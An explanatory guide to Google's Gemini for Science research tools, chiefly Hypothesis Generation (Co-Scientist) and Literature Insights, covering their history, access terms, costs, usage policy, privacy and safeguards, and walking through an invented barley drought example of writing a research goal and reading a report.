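# Google's Hypothesis Generation and Literature Insights tools for researchers

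## What Google released in May 2026

Gemini for Science is a collection of experimental AI tools for scientific research, named after Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google announced it on 19 May 2026, during its annual I/O developer conference. Quartz (2026) described the tools as aids for generating ideas, running computational experiments and getting through the literature. According to Google's intended-use policy, they suit researchers in any discipline who are planning experiments or developing computational methods, though life scientists have tested them most thoroughly so far.

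In the launch post, *Gemini for Science*, Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud, and Yossi Matias, head of Google Research, argue that collective knowledge now grows so fast that individual scientists struggle to see the whole picture. They write that breakthroughs often depend on connecting scattered findings, which can take weeks or months by hand, and that no human can synthesise the millions of papers that appear each year. Matias (2026) repeated the point nine days later in *A New Era of Discovery*. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) had already made much the same case for Google in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, citing the gene-editing method CRISPR as a discovery that drew on several fields, from microbiology to molecular biology. None of these posts estimates the harm from this overload, such as missed discoveries or duplicated experiments.

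The collection centres on three experiments at Google Labs, the part of Google that offers unfinished products to the public. Hypothesis Generation runs Co-Scientist, Google's system for producing research hypotheses. It takes a research problem and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with clickable citations. Literature Insights searches for papers and arranges them in a table with columns the user can define. Users can ask questions about the papers in a chat, or turn them into reports, slide decks, infographics and audio or video overviews. Computational Discovery writes and scores thousands of variants of a computer program in parallel, so that a scientist can try many ways of modelling a problem such as solar forecasting. Google also released Science Skills, a bundle that connects AI agents on platforms such as Antigravity, Google's software-development tool, to more than 30 life-science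 databases and tools.

Google has continued to rearrange these parts. By November 2026, it had announced on its product page, *Gemini for Science*, that Labs was bringing its science experiments together in a shared workbench. On 1 December, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, introduced two more skills, one for curating datasets and one for checking citations, so Google now offers help with the literature in more than one place.

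### Language models, agents and grounding

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text is likely to continue. It answers a question by generating such a continuation, a fragment of a word at a time, without looking up facts. It can therefore produce fluent statements that are false or cite papers that do not exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

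An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and some tools, which it uses over several steps. For example, an agent can query UniProt, a public database of proteins, and use the record it receives to form the next query, whereas a model without tools can answer a question about a protein only from what it learned in training. A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents and passes the output of one to another. Co-Scientist is one such system, with six specialised agents and a supervisor that coordinates them. Some of the agents write hypotheses, while others criticise or rank them. All of them run on Gemini, so a gap in the model's knowledge may affect both the agents that write hypotheses and those that criticise them.

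Grounding means tying a model's statements to sources that the reader can check. Google's plainest account of it is *Introducing NotebookLM* (Martin and Johnson, 2023), which describes the research assistant that Literature Insights is built on. In NotebookLM, the user selects a set of documents, the model answers from those documents alone, and each answer comes with the most relevant passages quoted from them. Martin and Johnson wrote that grounding did "seem to reduce" the risk of hallucination, but that users should still check the answers against the original material.

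Co-Scientist draws on a much wider range of sources than NotebookLM. It searches the web and queries specialised databases, including UniProt and ChEMBL (a database of drug-like molecules), then cross-checks its claims against the literature and data, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). This makes its reports harder for the reader to assess. A NotebookLM user who has chosen twenty documents knows roughly what is in them and what is missing, but the reader of a Co-Scientist report has to judge which sources the system selected as well as how it used them.

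Google's statements differ on how far users can rely on the results. Kohli and Matias write that Hypothesis Generation's claims are "deeply verified", to ensure "absolute rigor", but the intended-use policy requires users to verify every claim and data point against the sources. The policy is the safer guide, because a clickable citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim.

### Summarising, proposing and testing

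A hypothesis is a proposed answer to an open question, precise enough that an experiment could produce evidence against it. Producing one is a different task from summarising what is known or testing whether the proposal is true. Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, was one of the first problems on which Google tried Co-Scientist, and it illustrates the difference. A literature summary might include the findings that a certain drug blocks a certain protein and that some leukaemia cells depend on that protein. A hypothesis based on those findings would be that the drug will stop those cells from growing, at a dose a patient could realistically receive. To test it, someone has to put the drug on the cells and measure what happens. Biologists call this a wet-lab test, meaning an experiment on physical material rather than a computation.

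A reader can check a summary sentence by sentence against the cited papers, because everything in it should already appear in one of them. This doesn't work for the central claim of a new hypothesis, which no paper contains yet. Citations can support the premises (that the drug blocks the protein, that the cells need it) but don't establish the conclusion, so a proposal with flawless references can still fail in the lab.

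Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that Co-Scientist should go beyond literature review and "deep research" products and "uncover new, original knowledge". That overstates what the system produces unaided, since an untested proposal is not yet knowledge. Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses through an "idea tournament", a long series of pairwise comparisons, but this doesn't test them because it only compares written arguments. The policy for the Labs experiments is more modest. Under it, their output is a starting point, the experiments are not meant to automate the whole research process, and the user is responsible for all further testing.

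Google DeepMind describes the search for promising ideas as a significant bottleneck. A later study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech suggests that for many researchers the bottleneck is further along in the research process. The study included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that respondents estimated AI saved them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Hall's article on the study for *Scientific American*, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly concluded that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

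These self-reports are about AI in general, not Google's two tools specifically, but they are relevant to what a researcher should want from Hypothesis Generation. A laboratory that already has more ideas than it has time to test benefits from having them ranked correctly, or from a good reason to drop a weak one before spending money on it, but gains little from more ideas.

### From AI co-scientist to Hypothesis Generation

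Google first presented Co-Scientist on 19 February 2025, under the name "AI co-scientist". The version that Gottweis and Natarajan described ran on Gemini 2.0. A scientist stated a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returned hypotheses, an overview of the research area and experimental protocols. The scientist could also supply initial ideas or comment on the output. Google and its academic partners tried the system on three problems, in leukaemia, liver fibrosis and antimicrobial resistance, and compared its proposals with laboratory results. Research organisations could apply to use it through Google's Trusted Tester Program.

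In the 2025 presentation, Gottweis and Natarajan listed four areas for improvement: literature review, fact-checking, cross-checks with external tools, and the system's automatic scoring of its own output. They also wanted larger evaluations, with more experts and a wider range of research goals.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, widened access in December 2025 by offering the system to scientists at all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories. Kohli and Lue, in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, described the offer as part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up American science with AI. By May 2026 the pharmaceutical company Daiichi Sankyo and the agricultural company Bayer Crop Science were also using Google Cloud's version for large organisations, which was still in preview.

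On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published "Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist", with Juraj Gottweis as first author. The public release came the same day, when Google DeepMind announced that individual researchers would get Co-Scientist through Hypothesis Generation. The release was gradual, and researchers had to register their interest first. Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud and Google Labs developed Hypothesis Generation together. Researchers from more than 100 institutions helped develop and test Co-Scientist.

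Google's description of the system had changed in the intervening fifteen months. Google DeepMind now stated that most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses, which is relevant to the fact-checking problem that Gottweis and Natarajan had named. The announcement gives no error rate from before or after the change, so it is unclear how much the extra checking helps. It also refers only to "Gemini", with no version number. Kohli and Lue were already writing about Gemini 3 in December 2025, and the tool very probably runs on a later model than the one behind the first laboratory results. Those results are evidence about the approach but do not directly measure the current product, which may do better on the same problems or may simply do something different.

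### From Project Tailwind to Literature Insights

NotebookLM is older than Co-Scientist and began as a much smaller project. A team in Google Labs started on it in mid-2022, aiming to use a language model to help people think and write from sources they already had. Gartenberg (2025) recounts in *The inside story of building NotebookLM* that four or five people, working part-time, built the first prototype in six weeks. Google showed it at the I/O conference in 2023 as Project Tailwind. That July it renamed the product NotebookLM and opened it to a small group of users in the United States, with a waiting list for others. At first it accepted only Google Docs. It summarized each document and suggested questions, and users could then ask their own.

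In December 2023 Google opened NotebookLM to adults across the United States and began running it on Gemini Pro, according to Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini Pro-Powered NotebookLM in the U.S.* By September 2024 it was available worldwide in more than 100 languages. Google Workspace's *NotebookLM now available as an Additional Service* (2024) formally offered it to customers of Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. In October 2024, Spielman and King announced in *New in NotebookLM* that Google was removing the "Experimental" label; millions of people were using the product by then. Google added Audio Overviews, which turn a set of sources into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, in September 2024 and Video Overviews in July 2025. Literature Insights offers both formats.

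Literature Insights mainly adds steps before the chat with a fixed set of sources that NotebookLM users already know. It first searches the scientific literature and builds a comparison table from the results. The original NotebookLM began with documents the user already had, though Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* explains that it can now look for new sources too. Because the search and tables in Literature Insights are new, NotebookLM's three years of public use provide little evidence of how well the tool finds the right papers or fills in its tables. Google Labs still lists Literature Insights among its experiments.

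Google announced on 16 July 2026, two months after the launch of Gemini for Science, that it was renaming NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook. In the announcement, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, Woodward (2026) put the number of users at more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations. Google had already added notebooks to its Gemini chat app earlier that year and synchronised them with NotebookLM (Google, *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects*, 2026). Woodward stressed that Gemini Notebook remains the same standalone product, but it can now also write and run code for data analysis, initially for subscribers to the more expensive plans. Google Workspace told business customers the same day, in a notice also titled *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026), that the new name and logo could take several weeks to appear everywhere and that existing links would redirect.

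Google has been slower to update the product's name in the documentation of the science tools. Kohli and Matias introduced Literature Insights as "built with Google NotebookLM". In August 2026 the help page for the other tool, Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, still directed users to a button labelled "Open in NotebookLM". NotebookLM is therefore the more practical name for describing these two tools, though "Gemini Notebook" in a Google menu refers to the same product.

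## How researchers get access, and on what terms

Individual researchers apply for Hypothesis Generation and Literature Insights through Google Labs. Companies and public institutions can instead get Co-Scientist from Google Cloud, which sells computing services to organisations. Labs users must follow a short usage policy, while Google Cloud customers sign a contract with its own terms for Co-Scientist.

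### Registering through Google Labs

A researcher applies by filling in an interest form on the Google Labs science page. Google warns that this does not guarantee access, and it emails instructions to the people it selects. The help page gives no selection criteria or typical waiting time, so a laboratory cannot count on having Hypothesis Generation by the start of a project.

For the best experience, Google recommends using the tool on a desktop computer, in Chrome, with a stable internet connection. It does not say whether the tool works on a phone or in another browser.

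These instructions apply to Hypothesis Generation. Applicants for Literature Insights probably go through a similar process, because Kohli and Matias sent people interested in any of the three Labs experiments to the same registration page.

### How far access has opened

Google gave two different timetables on launch day. Kohli and Matias wrote that Google would gradually open access to the experiments "starting today", while Google DeepMind said the rollout of Hypothesis Generation would begin "in the coming weeks". Both statements could be true if Google opened another experiment first. Google DeepMind's timetable is the better guide for Hypothesis Generation because it refers specifically to that tool.

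Between the start of May and 23 June 2026, Google added Hypothesis Generation to the listed benefits of Google AI Ultra, its top AI subscription for consumers. Yet in late August the tool's own help page still limited access to people who had registered through the interest form. Google has not explained the discrepancy. Subscribers may still need to be selected, or one of the pages may have been out of date. It would be unwise to buy an Ultra subscription just for Hypothesis Generation without first confirming that it includes access.

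Google does not appear to have announced general access to the tools between August and early December 2026, or to have said how many researchers it has admitted.

It is also unclear which countries the rollout covers. Google marks several Ultra benefits as US-only, but not Hypothesis Generation. This is weak evidence that the tool is available elsewhere, because a separate Google page on restrictions by feature had no entry for it in late May. The same page lists NotebookLM as available in more than 180 countries and regions but doesn't mention Literature Insights. In August, Google Labs described all three experiments on its science page without naming any countries.

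Google has not said in its help pages whether researchers can register for the science experiments with Google Workspace accounts, which many universities give their staff. It excludes Workspace accounts, including education accounts, from Search Labs, a separate programme for trying out new search features.

### What a run costs

Google charges for at least some use of Hypothesis Generation. According to the help page, Google may refund the AI credits charged for a failed run, meaning one that did not finish, if the user contacts support for Google One, its consumer subscription service. AI credits are the units Google sells for extra use of its AI products. A run counts as failed only if its status is "Failed", so this rule does not entitle a user to a refund for a complete report full of weak hypotheses.

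Neither the help page nor the Ultra page lists the price of a run. Google also has not said how many runs, if any, an Ultra subscription includes, or whether a researcher who gets access through the interest form needs a paid plan.

Google changed how it supplies credits during the same period. At the start of May, Ultra subscribers received 25,000 credits a month and could buy more for $25, $50 or $200. The June page no longer mentions a monthly allowance and instead says that subscribers can buy credits. It lists Google Flow (a video tool), Antigravity and "other products" as accepting them. The help page suggests that Hypothesis Generation is one of these other products.

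In Antigravity, the number of credits Google deducts depends on the model and the complexity of the request. If Google charges for Hypothesis Generation in the same way, a long run will use more credits than a short one, and users may not know the exact price in advance. Until Google publishes a price, researchers can roughly estimate it by comparing their credit balance before and after a short first run. Google also limits how many runs a user can have in progress at once, because each run takes a lot of computing power.

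Even less is known about the cost of Literature Insights. The June list of Ultra benefits includes NotebookLM but not Literature Insights. Ultra subscribers can put up to 600 sources in a NotebookLM notebook, compared with 300 on the Pro plan and 100 on Plus. Google has not said whether these limits apply to Literature Insights.

### The Intended Use Policy

The policy covers all of the Labs science experiments. Google last modified it on 28 April 2026, three weeks before the launch, and reserves the right to change it. The policy names scientific researchers as the intended users but does not require a degree or a post at an institution. It sets no penalties for misuse.

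Users are required to verify every claim and data point, which involves more than clicking on the links in a report. Google tells them to check claims against the citations provided and against "defensible evidence". Because the system chose the citations itself, it may have found three papers that support a proposal and missed a fourth that contradicts it, so users also have to search for evidence against the idea. The citation-checking skill that Mazumdar and colleagues introduced may help with the citations. The time all this takes depends on how often the claims are wrong.

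Google also expects users to meaningfully modify the output before using it. Following a suggested protocol word for word is outside the intended use, even if the user has read it carefully and found no errors.

The policy rules out clinical use, individual medical advice, and any reliance on the tools that could expose people to risk, "including through any human subject research". A biologist can use a Hypothesis Generation report to choose a drug to test on cells, but a doctor cannot use the same report to choose a patient's treatment. The policy is less clear on whether a hospital can try the drug in patients after it succeeds in cells and animals. The most natural reading is that the decision to run the trial must rest on the laboratory evidence, and that the tool's report cannot be part of the safety case.

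The restriction on human-subject research affects much of psychology and public health, and the policy makes no exception for low-risk work such as surveys. A psychologist could probably still use Literature Insights to review past studies, since this involves no new participants. Whether they could use Hypothesis Generation to design an experiment with volunteers is much more doubtful, and is a question for their ethics board.

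On the help page, Google also asks researchers who publish work that used Hypothesis Generation to cite the *Nature* article on Co-Scientist. It recommends a sentence for the methods section with the tool's name, the stages of research where the authors used it, and the date. The date is useful because the suggested wording doesn't include a model version, and Google can change the model behind the tool. Readers still wouldn't know what the authors asked or which proposals they rejected, so it makes sense for researchers to keep the research goal and the full report too.

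### Safeguards against misuse

Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist underwent extensive internal and external safety evaluations. Because the system had proved capable in the life and physical sciences, the company also arranged evaluations of possible chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It describes these misuse evaluations as independent, but its announcement does not name the evaluators or give any results.

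Google DeepMind used the findings to build custom safety classifiers, models that sort text into categories. They flag unethical research goals and are meant to make the system less likely to show unsafe information. According to Google Cloud's documentation for organisations, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the agent that reviews hypotheses for correctness and quality also checks their safety.

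Google DeepMind's announcement does not report how many dangerous goals the classifiers miss or how many legitimate ones they flag. Wrongly flagged goals are the more immediate concern for most users. A virologist studying how a pathogen evades the immune system might describe the problem in much the same words as someone planning to make the pathogen more dangerous. Google promotes Co-Scientist for work on antimicrobial resistance, so it presumably does not want to block all research on harmful microbes. But the announcement does not explain what happens to a goal after a classifier flags it, or whether the researcher can appeal.

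These checks cover only the system's inputs and outputs. They can't replace an institution's own biosafety review, because Google has no control over what a laboratory does with a report.

### Unpublished ideas and data

Google advises users to describe their research goal as precisely as possible. A precise goal includes the problem, the approaches being considered and any constraints on the solution. If the project is unpublished, this may be most of what a competitor would want to know. Researchers therefore need to know who can read their goals, how long Google keeps them and whether Google uses them to train models.

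Neither the Intended Use Policy nor the page on how to use the tool addresses any of these questions. Google's *Help with Hypothesis Generation* does list a page on downloading one's data. For the rest, researchers have to turn to Google's privacy terms for Labs. Until they have read these terms and any agreements with their employer or collaborators, they should keep patient records, details of partners' compounds and unpublished results out of the tool.

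Sharing a report by link may put a patent at risk, because the user has to turn on a setting called "Enable public sharing". In many countries, an inventor who makes an invention public before filing for a patent can lose the right to one. A patent lawyer could advise on whether an unlisted link counts as public, but users can easily avoid the question by downloading the report and sending the file through their institution's own systems. Anyone who has opened a report in NotebookLM and later wants to delete the project may need to check both products for copies.

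### The Google Cloud route

Organisations use Co-Scientist as an agent within Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's AI platform for businesses. Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories were already using it in private preview when the Labs tools launched. Kohli and Matias also mentioned the chemical company BASF and the payments company Klarna, but those two were using AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving algorithms.

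In July 2026, Google Cloud removed an older agent for generating ideas, and its *Gemini Enterprise release notes* recommend Co-Scientist or the Deep Research agent for hypothesis generation instead. AlphaEvolve became generally available that month, but Co-Scientist was still officially in preview in November.

Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported in August that Google Cloud would offer a pay-as-you-go option for Gemini Enterprise alongside its per-user subscriptions, with no minimum spend. Customers can set a monthly limit that pauses an agent once it has used up the budget. The pay-as-you-go edition requires an account that Google bills by invoice, which an organisation is more likely to have than a single researcher. These terms apply to the whole platform, and neither Axios nor the release notes give a price for a Co-Scientist run.

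If an administrator turns on the relevant setting, Google Cloud records who started each completed run, when it began, how long it took and how many tokens it used. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers commonly charge by the token. The organisation can keep this record without logging what users type. Since February 2026, however, administrators of Gemini Enterprise have been able to see audit logs of queries and responses. Google's release note does not specify whether the logs include research goals given to Co-Scientist, so employees should ask whether their employer can read those goals.

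Where Google processes data may also matter, particularly to hospitals and universities in Europe. In June, Google announced that the business version of NotebookLM met its requirements for storing and processing data in the European Union when users add sources or chat about them. The features that find new sources or produce reports, slide decks and audio overviews did not meet the processing requirement. An institution that has to keep all processing within the EU could therefore use NotebookLM to ask about papers it already had, but not to search for more.

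Google Cloud has loosened its contract terms for Co-Scientist. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, dated 18 November 2025, limited the product to evaluation and testing. By April 2026, Google Cloud had exempted several Gemini and other models from these limits, but not Co-Scientist. By November 2026, it had exempted Co-Scientist too.

| | Labs experiments | Google Cloud, November 2025 | Google Cloud, November 2026 |
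|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Not covered in the Intended Use Policy | Only with Google's written permission | Allowed through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| Sharing output with third parties | Users can create a public link | Only with Google's written permission | Allowed through the same platform |
| Publishing results | Google asks for a citation and suggests a methods statement | Only with prior written agreement and a citation | No special condition for Co-Scientist |
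| Clinical use and human-subject research | Outside the intended use | Outside the intended use | Outside the intended use |

Under the 2025 terms, a drug company needed Google's written permission to show a hypothesis to the contract laboratory that would test it. The company can now do this without permission if its use falls under the exemption. There is some doubt about whether Co-Scientist qualifies, because the exemption covers the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for developers (formerly Vertex AI), while according to the documentation Co-Scientist runs in the Gemini Enterprise app. A company with money at stake should ask Google to confirm in writing that the exemption applies.

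Google Cloud also removed a clause that specifically barred customers from using Co-Scientist in ways that break laws on human subjects, animal welfare or biosafety. Those laws still apply, as does Google's general acceptable use policy. The ban on academic dishonesty and plagiarism remains.

Google Cloud customers have the same duty to check the output as Labs users, but the Cloud terms word it more firmly. The Labs policy says the outputs "are not intended to be used" without review, verification and meaningful modification, while the Cloud terms say they "may not be used" without these steps.

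## Setting up a run and reading its report

To start a run in Hypothesis Generation, a user types a research question into a prompt box. An agent then interviews the user and turns the question into a research goal, the structured statement that the run is based on. A run can take several hours, and the user gets an email when the report is ready.

In this section's invented example, a plant-breeding group wants to know why one barley variety, A, copes with dry weather better than a related variety, B. The group's first prompt is "Why does variety A tolerate drought?"

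### From a question to a research goal

The interview takes the form of a chat, with a panel on the right that shows which elements of the goal the user has completed. Google suggests treating it as a conversation with "a highly competent collaborator". The finished goal has four elements:

- **Research challenge:** the main objective, including the problem, any specific targets and what would count as success.
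- **Focus area:** the fields of research in which the system will look for an answer.
- **Preferences:** how the user wants the research done, and any constraints on the solution.
- **Title:** an optional label, which the tool suggests and the user can change.

According to Google's policy, the Labs experiments analyse publicly available literature and data, so the barley group has to describe its unpublished results if it wants the system to use them.

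Suppose the group has run a greenhouse trial in which it withheld water for ten days around flowering. Variety A kept about 80% of its normal grain yield and variety B about 50%. Both flowered on the same day, and their roots had reached the bottom of the pots before the dry spell began. The group can use these facts to write a much better goal.

| Element | First draft | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
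| Research challenge | Why does variety A tolerate drought? | Find the mechanism that lets barley variety A keep about 80% of its grain yield after ten days without water around flowering, when variety B keeps about 50%. Both flower on the same day, and their roots reach the same depth. A successful answer names a process that differs between the varieties and a measurement that could rule it out. |
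| Focus area | Drought biology | Water loss through the leaves; survival of pollen during water shortage |
| Preferences | None | Hypotheses that two people can test in a greenhouse within six months, without genetic modification. Give more weight to evidence from barley or wheat than from other plants. |
| Title | Drought | Barley A and B: dry spell at flowering |

"Drought" can mean a dry spell that hits seedlings, flowering plants or ripening grain, and a variety that does well in one case may do badly in another. The group specifies ten days around flowering, which makes most research on seedlings irrelevant. "Tolerate" could mean that the plants survive, stay green or still produce grain. The group cares about grain, so it gives the yields. It also names variety B as a comparison, because otherwise any trait that helps barley in dry soil would answer the question, including traits that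 both varieties share.

Varieties often do well in dry years because they flower before the soil dries out or because their roots reach deeper water. The flowering dates and root depths rule out both explanations for the difference in this trial, and saying so at the start should save the group from reading several plausible proposals about roots. The group asks for a measurement that could show the answer is wrong because an idea such as "variety A manages its water better" is too vague to test.

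The focus area controls where the system looks. According to Google DeepMind, one of Co-Scientist's agents proposes initial focus areas, so a user who writes only "drought biology" probably leaves most of this choice to the system. But a narrow focus can exclude the right answer. If the group had named only the leaves, the report might have contained a dozen ideas about leaf pores and none about pollen, even though a water shortage around flowering can make pollen sterile. It is safer to include a field in the first run unless there is a good reason to exclude it.

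The preferences filter out ideas that may be sound but that this group can't use, such as disabling a gene in variety A to see what happens. Much of plant genetics comes from thale cress, a small weed whose mechanisms may not operate in a cereal, so the group also uses the preferences to give such evidence less weight. It doesn't exclude the evidence, because a study in thale cress might contain the only clue. The title is just for finding the goal again later, and Google suggests adding an emoji to it.

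### Choosing the kind of challenge

The barley group is looking for a mechanism, one of eight kinds of challenge Google gives as examples. The same greenhouse trial could lead to any of the eight.

| Kind of challenge | What the barley group might ask (invented) |
|---|---|
| Predicting what happens next | What would happen to variety A's yield if the dry spell lasted twenty days? |
| Finding a mechanism of action | How does variety A keep its yield? |
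| Evaluating a rationale | Does published evidence support our view that variety A closes its leaf pores earlier? |
| Choosing the top candidates to test | Which of these twelve genes, all of which differ between the varieties, should we study first? |
| Reversing a biological outcome | How could variety B recover its grain yield after a dry spell? |
| Explaining why something would fail | Why might variety A do badly on a farm despite its greenhouse results? |
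| Requesting a design | What experiment would separate the effects of leaf water loss from those of pollen damage? |
| Suggesting an alternative strategy | If crossing A with B doesn't transfer the trait, what else could we try? |

Asking for a mechanism produces more ideas to test, so a laboratory with a backlog may get more from the questions about candidates, rationales and likely failure. New users can look through the case studies on the tool's home page before writing their own goal. Google is working with scientists to add more case studies.

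Two groups that used earlier versions of Co-Scientist have published what they asked it. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study pieces of DNA that live inside bacteria and spread in virus-like shells. One family of these elements can build the shell but not the tail needed to enter a new cell. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team gives its question in one sentence: how could these elements spread across bacterial species? The team already knew the answer from unpublished experiments. Jessica Sacher, who interviewed both scientists for an episode that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, said they gave the system the question and a little background, but none of the unpublished data. The challenge therefore specified the puzzle but left the type of explanation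 open.

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) narrowed the subject instead. The team, from Stanford University, Google and other institutions, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. It asked for experimentally testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which are chemical changes to DNA and the proteins around it that affect which genes are active. In the current tool, this restriction would go under the focus area. It gave the team a manageable set of targets but excluded drugs that work in other ways from the request.

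### Standard and Advanced runs

After the interview, the tool prepares the final specifications, which the user can open and review. A careful review is worthwhile because it is the last chance to catch a mistake before the run uses credits. If the specifications had shortened the barley group's challenge to "drought stress in barley", for example, most of the work in the interview would have been lost.

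The user then clicks "Configure Run" and chooses a Standard Run or an Advanced Run. Google recommends a Standard Run for quicker results while testing and refining a goal. An Advanced Run provides a deeper and more comprehensive analysis, and its suggestions may be more nuanced or diverse. The estimate of several hours applies to runs in general. Google's instructions don't specify how much longer an Advanced Run takes or compare the quality of the two types.

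A user can have up to three Standard Runs and one Advanced Run in progress at the same time. Google's instructions list no daily or monthly maximum, though the cost in credits may impose one in practice.

The barley group would do best to start with a Standard Run, which is quicker and can show whether the goal needs rewording, as it would if half of the ideas were about roots. The group could also run the same goal twice. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an idea that ranks near the top both times is less likely to be there by chance. This still wouldn't show that the idea is true, since both runs use the same system and much the same literature. Once the group has settled on a goal, it can decide whether an Advanced Run is worth the extra time.

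Users' accounts of the time saved need some care. Il Sole 24 Ore's *«Risolto in poche ore il lavoro di mesi»* ("months of work solved in a few hours", 2026) is an interview with Filippo Menolascina of the University of Edinburgh, who had been testing the system for months. He is not a neutral observer, because Google DeepMind thanks him for his collaboration on Co-Scientist. In The Cognitive Revolution, Costa describes an earlier run, before the question about shells and tails, in which his laboratory asked the system how conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one bacterium to another, begins. According to Costa, this question had been open for 70 years. The system returned five hypotheses, and the team realised that it would need many months to find out whether the top one was correct. A run may well save months of reading and thinking, but testing a hypothesis in the laboratory can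 still take months.

### Reading the ideas

Finished reports appear in a list with the user's drafts and the runs still in progress. Google advises refreshing the browser if a new report is missing. Each report has four tabs, called Ideas, Knowledge Base, Summary and Run Specifications.

The Ideas tab lists all the proposals in order of Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in the idea tournament. The tool also sorts them into two groups, High Potential and Non-Viable, but Google doesn't explain where the boundary lies. With only two groups, some ideas that are merely unlikely or hard to test must get a label that sounds too definite.

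Suppose the barley group's top idea is that variety A's pollen survives the dry spell because its anthers, the parts of the flower that produce pollen, store more sugar. The second is that its leaf pores close sooner. One of the Non-Viable ideas is that variety A has deeper roots. The group can dismiss this one immediately, but it should still read the rest of the list. The system might have rejected an idea because published studies of other barley varieties found no effect, and the group may know something unpublished about variety A.

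The Imperial team benefited from reading past the top-ranked idea. That idea was that the shells pick up tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and it matched the team's unpublished result. Another idea was that the elements might spread by conjugation. Penadés told The Cognitive Revolution that his group had started to investigate this, and the team confirms in its paper that some of the five highest-ranked hypotheses led to new lines of research.

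Penadés also said that the output contained "the final picture", that shells and tails combine, but not how this happens, and that it lacked many of the new concepts in the team's own paper. The system did suggest looking at two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The team already knew that these proteins determine which tails a shell can bind. A researcher without that knowledge would have had a correct idea and a good place to start, but would still have needed to work out most of the explanation.

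Ideas can also vary in how specific they are. Guan and colleagues list three hypotheses that the system produced for their request about liver scarring. The first two concern particular chemical changes near the genes that produce scar-forming cells. The third, that researchers should use drugs to test whether epigenomic changes matter, is really a method. The most practical suggestion was to block three specific kinds of protein, because the team could test this with existing compounds. The system also recommended measuring gene activity in individual cells, and the team then did so in more than 600,000.

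For this reason, it helps to split each idea into a claim and a test. In the barley example, the claim is that extra sugar in the anthers keeps variety A's pollen alive. To test it, the group could measure the sugar and count the living pollen grains in both varieties on the tenth day without water. If variety B has as much living pollen as variety A, the idea is wrong, however high its rating. If an idea doesn't suggest a test, the group must devise one before it can compare the idea with the others.

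### Using the rest of the report

The Knowledge Base holds the detailed technical material and data behind the report. The barley group would use it to check the premises of the top idea, such as whether barley pollen depends on sugar in the anthers, before reading the cited papers. The Summary gives an overview of the whole run. It is a convenient introduction for a colleague, but a poor basis for choosing an experiment because it is likely to omit details that matter to the choice.

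The Run Specifications tab lists the run's parameters and constraints, which can explain why an idea is missing from the report. For example, barley also stores sugar in its stems and moves it into the grain later, which could help a plant recover from a dry spell. If the report doesn't mention this, the omission isn't evidence against the idea, because the group's focus areas covered only leaves and pollen. The group could add stem reserves to the goal and start another Standard Run.

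The "Open Agent" button lets the user ask follow-up questions, which Google suggests for exploring specific ideas and weighing trade-offs. The barley group might ask which result would distinguish the pollen idea from the leaf-pore idea, or which of the two would be cheaper to rule out. Google doesn't say whether this agent searches the literature again or works only from the report, so any new claim in its answers needs the same checking as the report.

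### Exporting and sharing

The button "Open in NotebookLM" lets a group question the report alongside papers of its own choosing.

But if the report is the notebook's only source and misdescribes a paper, NotebookLM can repeat the error and cite the report as support. Google describes exporting the goal report but doesn't mention exporting the papers cited in it, so users should add the most important ones themselves. The barley group could add the main studies of anther sugar and any paper it knows of that found no effect on pollen.

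Users can also download a report to read offline or archive. It is best to do this as soon as a run finishes, in case Google changes or closes the experiment.

To share a report online, the user clicks "Share", turns on "Enable public sharing" and copies a unique link. Google doesn't say in its instructions what visitors can see, whether they have to sign in, or whether the link expires. The link leads to the goal report, which includes the Run Specifications, so it is safest to assume that anyone with the link can read the whole report. In the barley example, this would include the unpublished yields of both varieties, the group's leading explanation and the limits of what the group can test.

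A user can check some of this by opening the link in a private browser window, without signing in, before sending it to anyone. This shows what a stranger would see at that moment, but not whether turning off public sharing later would disable the link. Nothing can recall copies that people have already made.

### Citing and disclosing the tool

Google provides ready-made references to the *Nature* article on Co-Scientist in several common citation styles. The article describes the system in general, so the reference doesn't lead readers to a particular group's run, and it doesn't replace references to the papers behind an idea. If the barley group tests the pollen hypothesis, it should read and cite the original studies of anther sugar.

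Google's suggested wording for the methods section has a similar limitation. It describes the tool as used for "hypothesis and experimental design generation and prioritization", which covers four activities. Many users will have used it for only some of these and should edit the sentence accordingly. The barley group might write: "We used Hypothesis Generation (Google Labs) on 3 and 5 November 2026, in two Standard Runs and one Advanced Run, to propose mechanisms. We tested the first and fourth of the ranked ideas and designed the experiments ourselves."

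This takes only two sentences, and readers learn that the group selected two ideas from a longer list. If one of them succeeds, a paper that mentions only that idea makes the tool look more accurate than it was. The group could also publish the research goal and the downloaded report as a supplement, once they no longer need to be confidential.

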